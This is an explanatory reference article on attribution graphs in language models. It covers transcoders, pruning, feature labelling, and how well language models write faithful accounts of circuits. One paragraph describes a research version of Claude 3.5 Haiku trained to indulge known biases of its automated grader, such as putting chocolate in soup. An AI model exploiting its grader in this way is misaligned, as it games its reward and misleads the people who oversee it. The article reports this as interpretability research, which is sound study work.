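# Language-model-written accounts of circuits and attribution graphs

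## What is an attribution graph, and what does a written account of one claim?

An attribution graph shows which internal parts of a language model contributed to its prediction of the next word for a given prompt, how much each part contributed, and which parts acted through which others. On March 27, 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers on the version that most researchers now use. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

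Someone then has to read the graph and describe in ordinary sentences what seems to have happened. People did this in the 2025 papers, and researchers have since also used language models to do it. The *target model* is the model whose output needs explaining, and the *writer model* is the one that reads the graph and writes the explanation. An *account* (called a "narrative" in some papers) is a step-by-step description of how the target model produced its output. An account is *faithful* if it is true of the computation that took place, but it can easily be plausible without being faithful. There is still little evidence on how well writer models do, and most of it comes from small studies, preprints and workshop papers.

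### Features and the replacement model

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) in a series of layers. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with large collections of neurons. An output is hard to explain by listing the neurons that fired, because a typical neuron fires for several unrelated things. This is probably because the model has more concepts to represent than neurons.

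Researchers get around this by training a *transcoder* to stand in for the MLP layers. It receives the same input and learns to reproduce the same output, but it has far more units, called *features*, and only a few are active at once. If $x$ is the target model's internal state at some position, the feature activations are $a = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)$, where JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The transcoder's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "Dallas", things to do with Texas, or a push towards saying "Austin" next. A short description of this kind is called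 a *feature label*.

There are two common designs, and the choice between them affects the story that an analyst ends up telling. A per-layer transcoder, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, define it, predicts one MLP layer's output from that layer's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues got a chain of seven steps from the per-layer design, every one of them a Copenhagen feature. The cross-layer design collapsed the whole chain into features of the first layer. That is much easier to read, but the authors point out that it may also hide something real, since Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other in the per-layer graph. So "how many steps did the model take?" has an answer that depends partly on the tool.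 (Some researchers do without transcoders altogether. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds its graphs on raw MLP neurons, and finds that about a hundred of them suffice to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.)

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which is a rather poor copy on its own. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, with easy prompts excluded. They therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output back in as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalization factors at the values they had when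 the original model ran on the prompt.

Researchers call the corrected version a *local replacement model*. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, it reproduces the original's behaviour exactly for that one prompt, with no such guarantee for any other. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Even on the given input, the two models may produce the same output by different mechanisms.

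### Nodes, edges and some arithmetic

The attribution graph is a diagram of this local replacement model's computation. It has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features (each at a particular token position), the error terms, and the candidate output tokens. An *error node* represents what the transcoder failed to reproduce at one place. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an analyst tracing a chain back to it has to stop there.

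An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ carries the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is a weight: how much the target's input would rise per unit of the source's activation, with all other features left out of it. That last condition is what makes the effect *direct*. Because the attention patterns and normalization are frozen, these effects are linear, and the values of all edges arriving at a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation, the number that goes into JumpReLU.

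As a three-node example with invented numbers, suppose a "Dallas" feature has activation 2 and feeds both a "Texas" feature and the output "Austin". The "Texas" feature also feeds "Austin".

| Edge | Source activation | Weight | Edge value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Texas → Austin | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Dallas → Austin | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

"Texas" has one incoming edge, which contributes 3, so its pre-activation is 3. If its threshold is 2, the pre-activation exceeds it and the activation is also 3. "Austin" has two incoming edges, which contribute 6 and 1, so its score is 7.

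The contribution to that 7 from Dallas by way of Texas is the Dallas activation times the weights along the path, or 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. The direct route contributes the remaining 2 × 0.5 = 1. Multiplying the edge values instead gives 3 × 6 = 18, which is meaningless because the second edge value already includes the Texas activation, so that activation gets counted twice. Edge values can be multiplied only after they are rescaled into shares of each node's input. Dallas supplies all of Texas's input and Texas supplies 6/7 of Austin's, so the route through Texas carries 1 × 6/7, or about 86%, and the direct route carries the other 14%.

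The arithmetic is exact for the run that took place, but it is much less reliable for predicting what would happen if an activation changed. If the Dallas activation were halved, Austin would drop from 7 to 3.5 if it scaled in proportion. But the input to Texas would be 1.5, which is below its threshold, so Texas would become inactive and Austin would fall to 0.5.

Freezing attention also means that the graph shows information arriving from an earlier word without showing why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the second but leaves out the interesting step, in which the model finds the word that followed "Aunt" last time. Some newer graphs are meant to fix this. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website where people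 build and share attribution graphs, featured a version from the OpenMOSS group that adds nodes for attention.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The cities above come from the introductory example in Lindsey and colleagues. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorized the ending from a near-identical sentence in its training data.

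The analysts began with a pruned graph, from which the software had removed the nodes and edges with the least estimated influence on the output. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They labelled each feature by looking at texts on which it is active. Then they sorted features that seemed to play the same role into groups, which they call *supernodes*: "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They drew arrows between the groups to show that "Dallas" feeds "Texas", "capital" feeds "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin". The resulting diagram, which reads almost like a sentence, shows a *circuit*, a subset of the model's parts and connections that the analysts believe produces the behaviour.

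That sentence leaves out much of the graph, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. One feature in the "Texas" group represents Texas law and government, which have little bearing on this prompt. Another feature, active just before the answer, makes the model less likely to say "Austin", and the researchers can only guess that it regulates confidence. The graph also contains direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features that bypass the "Texas" features. They conclude that the model uses both genuine two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

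Everything so far concerns the replacement model. To study Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues used *interventions*. In an intervention, researchers change an internal activation during a run, for instance by removing or amplifying a feature, and measure the effect on the output or on other features. With the public software of Hanna and colleagues, a user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature and its new value, and gets back the model's new output scores and feature activations. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running any interventions, so they could not redraw the groups to suit the results.

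They first set each group of features to a negative multiple of its original activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely changed "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "say a capital" produced completions that were not capitals. Next they ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, found the corresponding "California" features, and transplanted them into the Dallas run while suppressing "Texas". Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that a representation of the state helps produce the answer, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the shortcut.

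The technique in these papers guarantees some of the agreement between such tests and the graph. It holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph's direct edges. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most trust in changes to the final output, where the agreement could have failed.

The case holds up in at least one other model. In an August 2025 post by researchers at five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report a graph for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". This graph also has both the step through Texas and the shortcut.

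Anthropic's version for the general public, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), was published on the same day as the two papers. It describes features for "Dallas is in Texas" followed by a separate concept for "the capital of Texas is Austin", and concludes that Claude combines two separate facts rather than "regurgitating" a memorized answer. It includes the Sacramento experiment but omits the shortcut. An account can therefore be tidier than its graph even when no language model was involved in writing it.

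### What reading by hand costs

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, write that fully annotating a graph takes one to two researcher-hours, citing Lindsey and colleagues. Lindsey and colleagues' claim is slightly different. They write that, when the method works, the key mechanisms can emerge to a trained eye in under ten minutes and the overall picture is "usually clear within 1–2 hours", excluding follow-up experiments. Anthropic reports "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words. All of these estimates appear to be impressions from practice, and nobody seems to have timed the work.

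Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they add that this share is difficult to quantify precisely. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases they say they report only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. A reader who knows only the Dallas example will expect too much of a typical graph, and so might a model that has learned to write these accounts from such examples.

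Reading time became a bottleneck once anyone could make a graph. Anthropic released software that produces graphs for open models, announcing it in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 29, 2025). By August, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, according to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. At one to two hours each, reading them all would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping features automatically, by their output vectors or by their connections in the graph, but found that no automated method covered all the groupings they needed. In 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

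People were already using language models for a smaller task, describing single features. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues published *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. Patel and colleagues treat its approach as the standard one, which is to show a language model texts on which a feature is active and ask what they have in common. Hanna and colleagues note that how best to evaluate such descriptions is still an open question. The task is nevertheless well defined, because a label is one general statement about one feature, and anyone can check whether it picks out the texts on which that feature is active.

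An account of a whole graph, by contrast, covers one prompt and dozens or hundreds of units. Most of its content describes how the labeled units affect one another, using verbs such as "activates" and "leads to". Even accurate labels for every feature in the Dallas graph would not show whether Texas was an intermediate step in reaching the answer.

### Five kinds of claim

A single paragraph of such an account usually mixes several kinds of statement that need different evidence. The five kinds listed below are this reference's own division, not one taken from the papers.

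| Claim | In the Dallas case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What a node represents | "These features stand for Texas" | Texts on which the features are active, and texts on which they are not |
| That one node feeds another | "The Dallas features activate the Texas features" | An edge in the graph, and an intervention to confirm it in the target model |
| That a path matters | "The answer depends on the route through Texas" | The strength of that route compared with the others |
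| That the named steps are the whole explanation | "This is how the model arrives at Austin" | A measure of how much of the output the named steps account for |
| That changing a step would change the output | "With California in place of Texas, the model would say Sacramento" | The intervention itself |

People make mistakes even in claims about single nodes, which look the safest, and even on simple tasks. Ameisen and colleagues studied two-digit addition, where they could compare a feature's behaviour with every possible sum, and found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling from text examples alone. For example, they had labelled a feature as detecting sums ending in 5 when it actually detects one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. The two occur together in many texts, but the first is a result and the second is an intermediate step, so the wrong label puts the feature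 at the wrong step in the account of the computation.

A reader can look up any edge in the graph, and its value is exact for the local replacement model. Judging whether the path it lies on matters requires comparing that path with others. In the three-node example, "Dallas feeds Austin directly" is true, but a reader would be wrong to take it for the main route. The opposite mistake is to follow the strongest route and overlook the others. When Haiku answers "basketball" to a question about Michael Jordan's sport, the answer gets support from features specific to Jordan and, separately, from features that promote sports in general because the prompt contains the word "sport". Lindsey and colleagues call such parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception".

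Completeness is the easiest claim to make by accident. Few accounts state it outright, but when an account lists three steps and stops, readers assume there were only three. Whether the claim holds depends on *sufficiency*, which is how far the cited components alone account for the output. Ameisen and colleagues say they intentionally did not measure sufficiency for their simplified diagrams, because the diagrams leave out uninteresting but necessary parts, such as features that only register that a prompt is about mathematics. The human-made diagrams on which this genre is modeled therefore provide no evidence for claims of completeness.

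The last kind of claim does not follow from the third. An account can correctly describe a path as weak in the graph and still be wrong to conclude that interfering with it would have little effect. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to indulge certain known biases of an automated grader, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, whether or not it was suitable. When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the path from the grader-bias features to "chocolate" was quite weak, and several routes that did not involve those features contributed more. Yet inhibiting the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

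All five kinds of claim concern one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces." A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds in general, and the Austin graph can't directly show how a model stores facts about capitals. Supporting a general claim such as "the model finds capitals by first identifying the state" therefore takes many graphs or a different kind of experiment.

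## What does the language model read when it explains a graph?

A raw attribution graph is far too large to paste into a prompt, because it can have millions of edges even for a short sentence. Its feature nodes also contain no words, only numbers such as a layer, a token position and an activation. Software therefore prunes the graph, and then a language model or a set of rules labels each remaining feature and usually sorts the features into groups. The result then goes into the writer model's prompt as lines of text, JSON (a common format for structured data) or a picture. The writer model has no access to anything discarded in these steps unless it has tools for fetching more.

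### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune by *indirect influence*, an estimate of how much each node contributes to the output along every path, short or long. They start with a matrix $A$ in which the entry $A_{ji}$ is the weight of the edge from node $i$ to node $j$. They take absolute values and divide each row by its sum, so that $A_{ji}$ becomes the share of node $j$'s input that comes from node $i$. Multiplying shares along a path gives the contribution of that path, so $A^2$ contains the contributions of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives

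$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The influence of node $i$ on the output is then

$$\text{influence}_i = \sum_o p_o\,B_{oi}$$

where $o$ runs over the candidate output tokens and $p_o$ is the probability that the target model gives to each. (The published pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the probabilities in the other order. With its own definition of $A$, that would give every node an influence of zero, so anyone implementing it should use the formula above.)

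In the three-node Dallas example, "Texas" supplies 6/7 of the input to "Austin", so its influence is 6/7. "Dallas" supplies 1/7 directly and another 6/7 through "Texas", so its influence is 1. The two influences add up to more than 1 because the route through "Texas" counts towards both nodes.

To prune a graph, the software ranks the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down until their combined share of the total reaches a *cumulative threshold*. If five nodes hold 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the total, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three and a threshold of 0.4 keeps only the first. Ameisen and colleagues use about 0.8 for nodes, then prune the edges in the same way at about 0.98. An edge's score is its share of the receiving node's input multiplied by that node's influence. This pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They call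 the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and getting a graph that a person can read.

Reading 0.8 as "80% of the answer explained" would be a mistake. Ameisen and colleagues offer that sort of reading only "very roughly speaking", and the double counting in the Dallas example is one reason for caution. The ranking also uses absolute values, so a feature that strongly suppresses the answer ranks as high as one that strongly promotes it, and a writer model that receives only the ranking can't distinguish the two.

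Indirect influence tracks real effects fairly well. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn and measured how far the target model's output changed. A feature's influence predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and much better than its activation, which was the weakest of the three predictors. They also compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much the second feature changed when they removed the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, though their technique guarantees some of that agreement.

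How much a writer model reads depends heavily on the threshold. With Gemma-2-2B as the target model, Patel and colleagues get about 40 to 80 features per graph at a threshold of 0.4 and about 585 at 0.7, although the two sets of graphs come from different prompts. Their graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has 42 features at 0.4. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) starts from 1,182 features for the same prompt, using a cross-layer transcoder and a more permissive threshold. Two accounts of "the Dallas graph" may therefore be based on very different numbers of features.

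### Labels from example texts

Language models usually label a feature from texts on which it is active, but this works badly for features that serve to promote the next word. Such a feature may be active on "the" or "in", and the texts then seem to have nothing in common. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, June 2025) describes Neuronpedia's remedy, which is to also show the labelling model the tokens that the feature promotes most and a separate list of the tokens that come immediately after its strongest activations. If the second list has a pattern, the label takes the form "say X".

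In one of Lin's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had labelled a feature "citation numbers" using the older method. In the sampled texts, the token after the feature's peak activation was always "8", and the new method labels it "say 8". With the new label, a written account would describe the feature as representing what the model was about to output rather than something it had detected in the text. Lin expected the new method to be worse at subtle patterns that extend over long passages, but had not yet found an example.

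Patel and colleagues use a similar method in their 2026 workshop paper. For each feature, they give GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, five texts on which the feature is active, the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and the original prompt to resolve ambiguity. The model returns a name of one to five words and a short elaboration. To test these labels, they gave a language model the evidence for one feature and ten candidate labels, and it picked the right label 79.9% of the time, against 10% by chance. In early 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found human labels generally more reliable than automated ones, but they used other models and a different pipeline.

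Even an accurate label can mislead about a particular prompt. In the Dallas graph, GPT-5 mini labelled one feature "capital (economics)", and a human check confirmed that the feature's example texts are about finance and the economy. But the prompt has nothing to do with finance, and the feature is presumably active because the word "capital" appears in it. A writer model that relies on the label has to either ignore the feature or invent a role for it.

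### Labels from probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo label each feature by testing it on sentences close to the prompt. They first published this method, *probe prompting*, in November 2025, and the figures here come from the June 2026 revision.

A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five probes with similar wording, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". Software then records where in each probe every feature is most active, and how concentrated its activity is. Fixed rules turn this record into one of four roles and a name. In simplified form, and in order of priority, they are:

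| Behaviour on the probes | Role | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks on one and the same content word in at least 80% of the probes | Detector for a word | Texas |
| Peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", and sits in layer 7 or later | Promotes an output | Say (Austin) |
| Activity spreads over the whole sentence | Relationship | (containing) related |
| Most of what remains | Broader concept | Named by its strongest content word |

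One feature in the Dallas graph peaks on "is", so on that prompt alone it could be mistaken for a detector of the word "is". On the probes it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", with its highest activation on a "the" right before "capital". Its name under the rules is "Say (capital)".

For the Dallas prompt, the pipeline sorts 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups and leaves out the rest. About 53% of the influence from the input tokens to the output passes through the grouped features. A human-made version of the same graph on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five groups, and 30% of the influence passes through them. Higher coverage is expected with over twenty times as many features, so we can infer little about the quality of the labels from this difference.

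The better evidence comes from 44,596 interventions. Birardi and Paulo suppress the groups of features for one entity, such as Indiana and Indianapolis, amplify the corresponding groups from another entity's graph, and check whether Gemma-2-2B then gives the other entity's answer. As a control, they repeat the swap with the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers.

| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
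|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A second control used the features with the highest influence in the graph, regardless of their labels, and succeeded in no more than about 7% of pairs in any domain. So the labels carry information that the influence scores do not. The success rates are best cases, because for each pair Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a steering strength that worked, and counted a success if any attempt produced the target answer. Swapping all the groups at the default strength worked for about 31% of the state pairs. In a smaller comparison with Dallas as the target, groups from the pipeline redirected the answer from 40 of 49 other states and the human-made groups from 38,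 which is no real difference.

The procedure's labels also determine part of the explanation in advance. The probes come from concepts that a language model predicts will matter, so the group names tend to be those concepts. Only features in layer 7 or later can get a "Say" label, so an account in which "later layers promote the answer" may only restate that rule. Birardi and Paulo did not measure how sensitive the groups are to the thresholds, and all four domains involve two-step factual recall in English. When they ran the English version on a French prompt, the results were incoherent until they added a list of French function words.

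### Sorting the labels into groups

A list of hundreds of labelled features is still long and repetitive, so most pipelines group the features before the writer model reads them. They can group features by behaviour on probes, as above, or by "attribution profile", which describes what feeds a feature and what the feature affects. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced these profiles. Patel and colleagues tried the simpler method of asking GPT-5 mini to sort the labels into groups.

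GPT-5 mini receives each feature as one line with an ID and a description. It also sees the original prompt and the target model's three most likely next tokens. It first reads the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups and assigns features to them. It then receives the rest in batches of 50 and places each one in an existing group, in a new group (which should be rare) or in none. In a final pass, it merges equivalent groups, renames unclear ones, moves misplaced features and drops groups that seem irrelevant.

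The instructions encourage a tidy result. GPT-5 mini is told to produce a "cohesive attribution graph", exclude nearly all grammatical features, and drop groups without a clear connection to the prompt's "reasoning chain" or its predicted output, though it is also told to keep rival answers. Each group should also "feel connected to at least one other group in the graph", but GPT-5 mini doesn't receive the connections, so it can judge this only by what the labels mean. On the capitals prompts, the average graph had 44.6 features after pruning, of which 26.8 ended up in groups. Any account based on the groups would omit the other 40%.

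Grouping a graph costs about $0.05 at the 0.4 threshold and about $0.60 at 0.7. Neuronpedia's users had made 7,000 graphs by August 2025. Grouping them all would cost between $350 and $4,200, while people would need 7,000 hours or more to read them.

To judge the quality of the descriptions, Patel and colleagues used a language model to describe every group in 15 graphs that people had already annotated for Hanna and colleagues' software. In the *feature detection* test, another model call is given a group's description and ten feature labels, and must pick the one label that belongs to the group. In the *text detection* test, it is given the description and ten texts, and must pick the five that activate the group's features.

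| Grouping | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | – | 10% | 50% |

The pattern is much the same when Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 is the judge, except that the human groups are slightly ahead on text detection with both.

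GPT-5 mini's large lead on feature detection probably overstates its advantage over people. It formed its groups by comparing labels, and the test rewards groups whose labels resemble one another. People also group features by their connections. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, grouped three "digital" features because only the initial D mattered in an acronym. The test also takes its wrong options from ungrouped features. When GPT-5 mini has sorted the whole graph, these are mostly features it set aside as irrelevant, which are easy to tell apart from the grouped ones. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so many of their ungrouped features may closely resemble the grouped ones. GPT-5 mini and people score about the same on text detection, which depends less on labels.

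The test on capitals has a clearer standard of success. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and checked whether any group represented the intermediate step. In 97 cases one did. In two others the graph contained a feature for that step but GPT-5 mini hadn't grouped it, and in one the pruned graph had no such feature. When they set a group's features to zero, the probability of the correct capital fell, and when they doubled them, it rose, whether Gemma's original answer was right or wrong. So these groups affect the answer, and GPT-5 mini didn't just make them up from its own knowledge of geography.

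GPT-5 mini explained arithmetic graphs poorly. Lindsey and colleagues had found through human analysis that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel pathways, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. On about 200 addition prompts, GPT-5 mini produced groups such as "plus sign", "digit tokens" and "year digits". A language model classified all 1,885 group names and labeled only 12 as naming an arithmetic mechanism. Yet the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection in a sample of 20 graphs. Patel and colleagues conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works.

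### One list, two different graphs

GPT-5 mini receives no edges, layers or token positions. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this and call their grouping "naive". The missing information may not matter much for sorting labels, but it matters a great deal if a writer model then turns the groups into a step-by-step account.

Suppose the groups are "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In one graph, "Dallas" feeds "Texas" and "Texas" feeds "say Austin", which is two-step reasoning. In another, "Dallas" feeds "say Austin" directly, which is a shortcut, and "Texas" feeds only "say a capital". Both graphs have the same list of groups, so a writer model that reads only the list has no basis for choosing between them. It will probably describe the two-step version, because its training data includes the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital.

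Such a list can support only one of the five kinds of claim in the previous section, the claim about what a node represents, and that support is only as good as the labels. The list also shows that the features were influential enough to survive pruning. The other four kinds of claim need evidence that isn't in the list: edges and their weights, a record of what the pruning and grouping left out, or an intervention.

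Claims about order and place have the same problem, because the list would look the same whether they were true or false. "The model first identifies the state and then looks up its capital" is partly a claim about layers, since earlier layers feed later ones. "The model works out the state while reading the word Dallas" is a claim about token position.

The gap affects Patel and colleagues' own attempt to find interesting graphs automatically. They collected 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages where Gemma's most likely next word was correct but had a probability of at most 80%. After GPT-5 mini grouped the features, GPT-5.4 rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. They used the ratings to select ten graphs for human review and found two interesting.

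One graph was for the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". Groups related to rivers were active although the prompt never mentions water, and when Patel and colleagues let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They take this as a sign of planning ahead. The other graph was for a sentence about a film that won the Academy Award for Best, which Gemma continued with "Animated". In that graph, separate groups represented several award categories.

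GPT-5.4 had to judge, among other things, whether the groups "form a genuine chain" from input to output. It received the prompt, the predicted word, Gemma's confidence in that word, the groups and a sample of feature labels, but no edges, so it could only judge whether a chain would make sense. Patel and colleagues report no interventions on the two graphs they picked, so the river groups could reflect planning or simply be part of what makes "Fork" likely after "North". Since people reviewed only ten graphs, nobody knows how many of the other 990 were interesting. The experiment shows that a cheap filter can find graphs worth investigating, which is how Patel and colleagues present it.

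### Putting the edges back

The pruned graph file still contains the edges, so a pipeline can include them. Grouping makes this affordable. A table of all connections among 585 features would have more than 340,000 cells, while one for eight groups has 64. Ameisen and colleagues give a formula for the strength of the connection between two groups, a weighted average over the connections between their members. The pipeline then has to choose a format. The three-node example could look like any of these:

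| Format | The Dallas example |
|---|---|
| Labels only | `Dallas (city)`; `Texas (state)`; `say Austin` |
| Edge list | `Dallas -> Texas: 3`; `Texas -> Austin: 6`; `Dallas -> Austin: 1` |
| Adjacency list | `Texas receives: Dallas 3`; `Austin receives: Texas 6, Dallas 1` |
| JSON | `{"source": "Texas", "target": "Austin", "weight": 6}`, and so on for each edge |
| Image | Three boxes joined by arrows, with thicker arrows for stronger connections |

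An edge list and an adjacency list contain the same information, but a language model may not get the same answer from both. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues tested this in *Lost in Serialization* (2025) on 49 kinds of graph problem, such as counting edges, with six open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. Sorted edge lists gave about the same accuracy as the problems' original format. Adjacency lists changed the results on some tasks, and matrices often lowered accuracy considerably, perhaps because they are long and consist mostly of irrelevant entries. The two largest models were fairly steady across formats. Small models that other researchers had trained specifically on graph problems were the most sensitive.

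The study used abstract graphs with numbered nodes and one correct answer per question. Attribution graphs have meaningful labels and weights, and a writer model could use the labels to guess at a plausible account even if it had misread a connection. The graph's format might then have less effect on how the account sounds and more on whether it is true, but the study doesn't test this. One precaution is to give the model the same graph in two formats and check whether the account changes.

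Graphs already circulate as JSON files. Neuronpedia publishes a specification for these files, based on Anthropic's original format, so that its website can display graphs from any source. A file designed for display may not suit a language model, however. *Representation Matters* (2026) addresses the same problem for language models that use program graphs to find security flaws in code. The raw graph files contain visualization markup and boilerplate that lengthen the prompt without helping the model, so the paper's software rewrites them as compact text and keeps at most 450 edges per case. The rewritten text also omits the type of each edge. The comparable mistake in an attribution graph would be to omit the signs of the edges, which would make a feature that suppresses "Austin" look like one that supports it.

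An image avoids long lists but makes the numbers harder to read. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a web application that explains graphs of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The writer model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, accepts pictures as well as text. It first labels the features from the input tokens that activate them most, then receives a picture of the graph, arranged by layer, and a text summary of the most important feature activity. In the picture, a node's size and colour show its activation, and a line's thickness shows influence. This gives the writer model the layers and connections that Patel and colleagues' annotator lacks. But the text summary covers feature activity, so the writer model apparently gets the strength of a connection mainly from the thickness of a line.

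## What do fixed pipelines write from a graph?

In a fixed pipeline, the designers decide in advance what each language model will read and write. The model that writes the account can't request another feature or run an experiment to check it. Two systems from early 2026 work this way. ADAG, which Arora and colleagues published in April, labels each group of neurons with one to three words. ELIA, a web application by Eidt and Feldhus, produces paragraphs about how information moves through the graph.

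### Describing neurons by their causes and effects

ADAG works on raw MLP neurons rather than transcoder features, and its main target is Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Labels are usually based on the texts that most activate a unit and the tokens it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues think this evidence is too local. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer and found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects can also be distant. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributes most to a prediction is at an earlier token than the prediction itself.

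They therefore describe a neuron with two lists of numbers for each prompt. *Input attribution* has one entry per token of the prompt, and *output contribution* has one entry per candidate next token:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Contrib}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the numerical representation of token $i$, and $y_j$ is the score of candidate token $j$. The first formula gives the part of the neuron's activation that comes from token $i$, and the second gives the part of token $j$'s score that comes through the neuron. ADAG computes the derivatives in a version of the model that is linear around the given prompt, similar to the one used for transcoder graphs.

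In the three-node Dallas example, "Texas" has activation 3 and a weight of 2 into "Austin", so its output contribution is 6. "Dallas" has activation 2, and each unit of it raises "Austin" by 0.5 directly and by 1.5 × 2 = 3 through "Texas". Its contribution is 2 × 3.5 = 7, of which the direct edge accounts for only 1. Output contribution covers every route from a neuron to the output, so a description of it can't distinguish the direct route from the two-step one. ADAG computes the direct edges between neurons separately.

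To group neurons, ADAG compares every pair on each prompt. It measures how similar their input attributions and their output contributions are, sets negative similarities to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low unless both are high. ADAG then averages the results over the prompts in which both neurons appear and uses spectral clustering to sort the neurons into groups. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

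For questions about US state capitals, they chose 64 groups of neurons. Almost no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under simpler clustering methods. This matters for labelling because no short label can describe a group whose members cancel each other out. The groups still overlap a good deal, with a silhouette score (a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1) of only 0.19.

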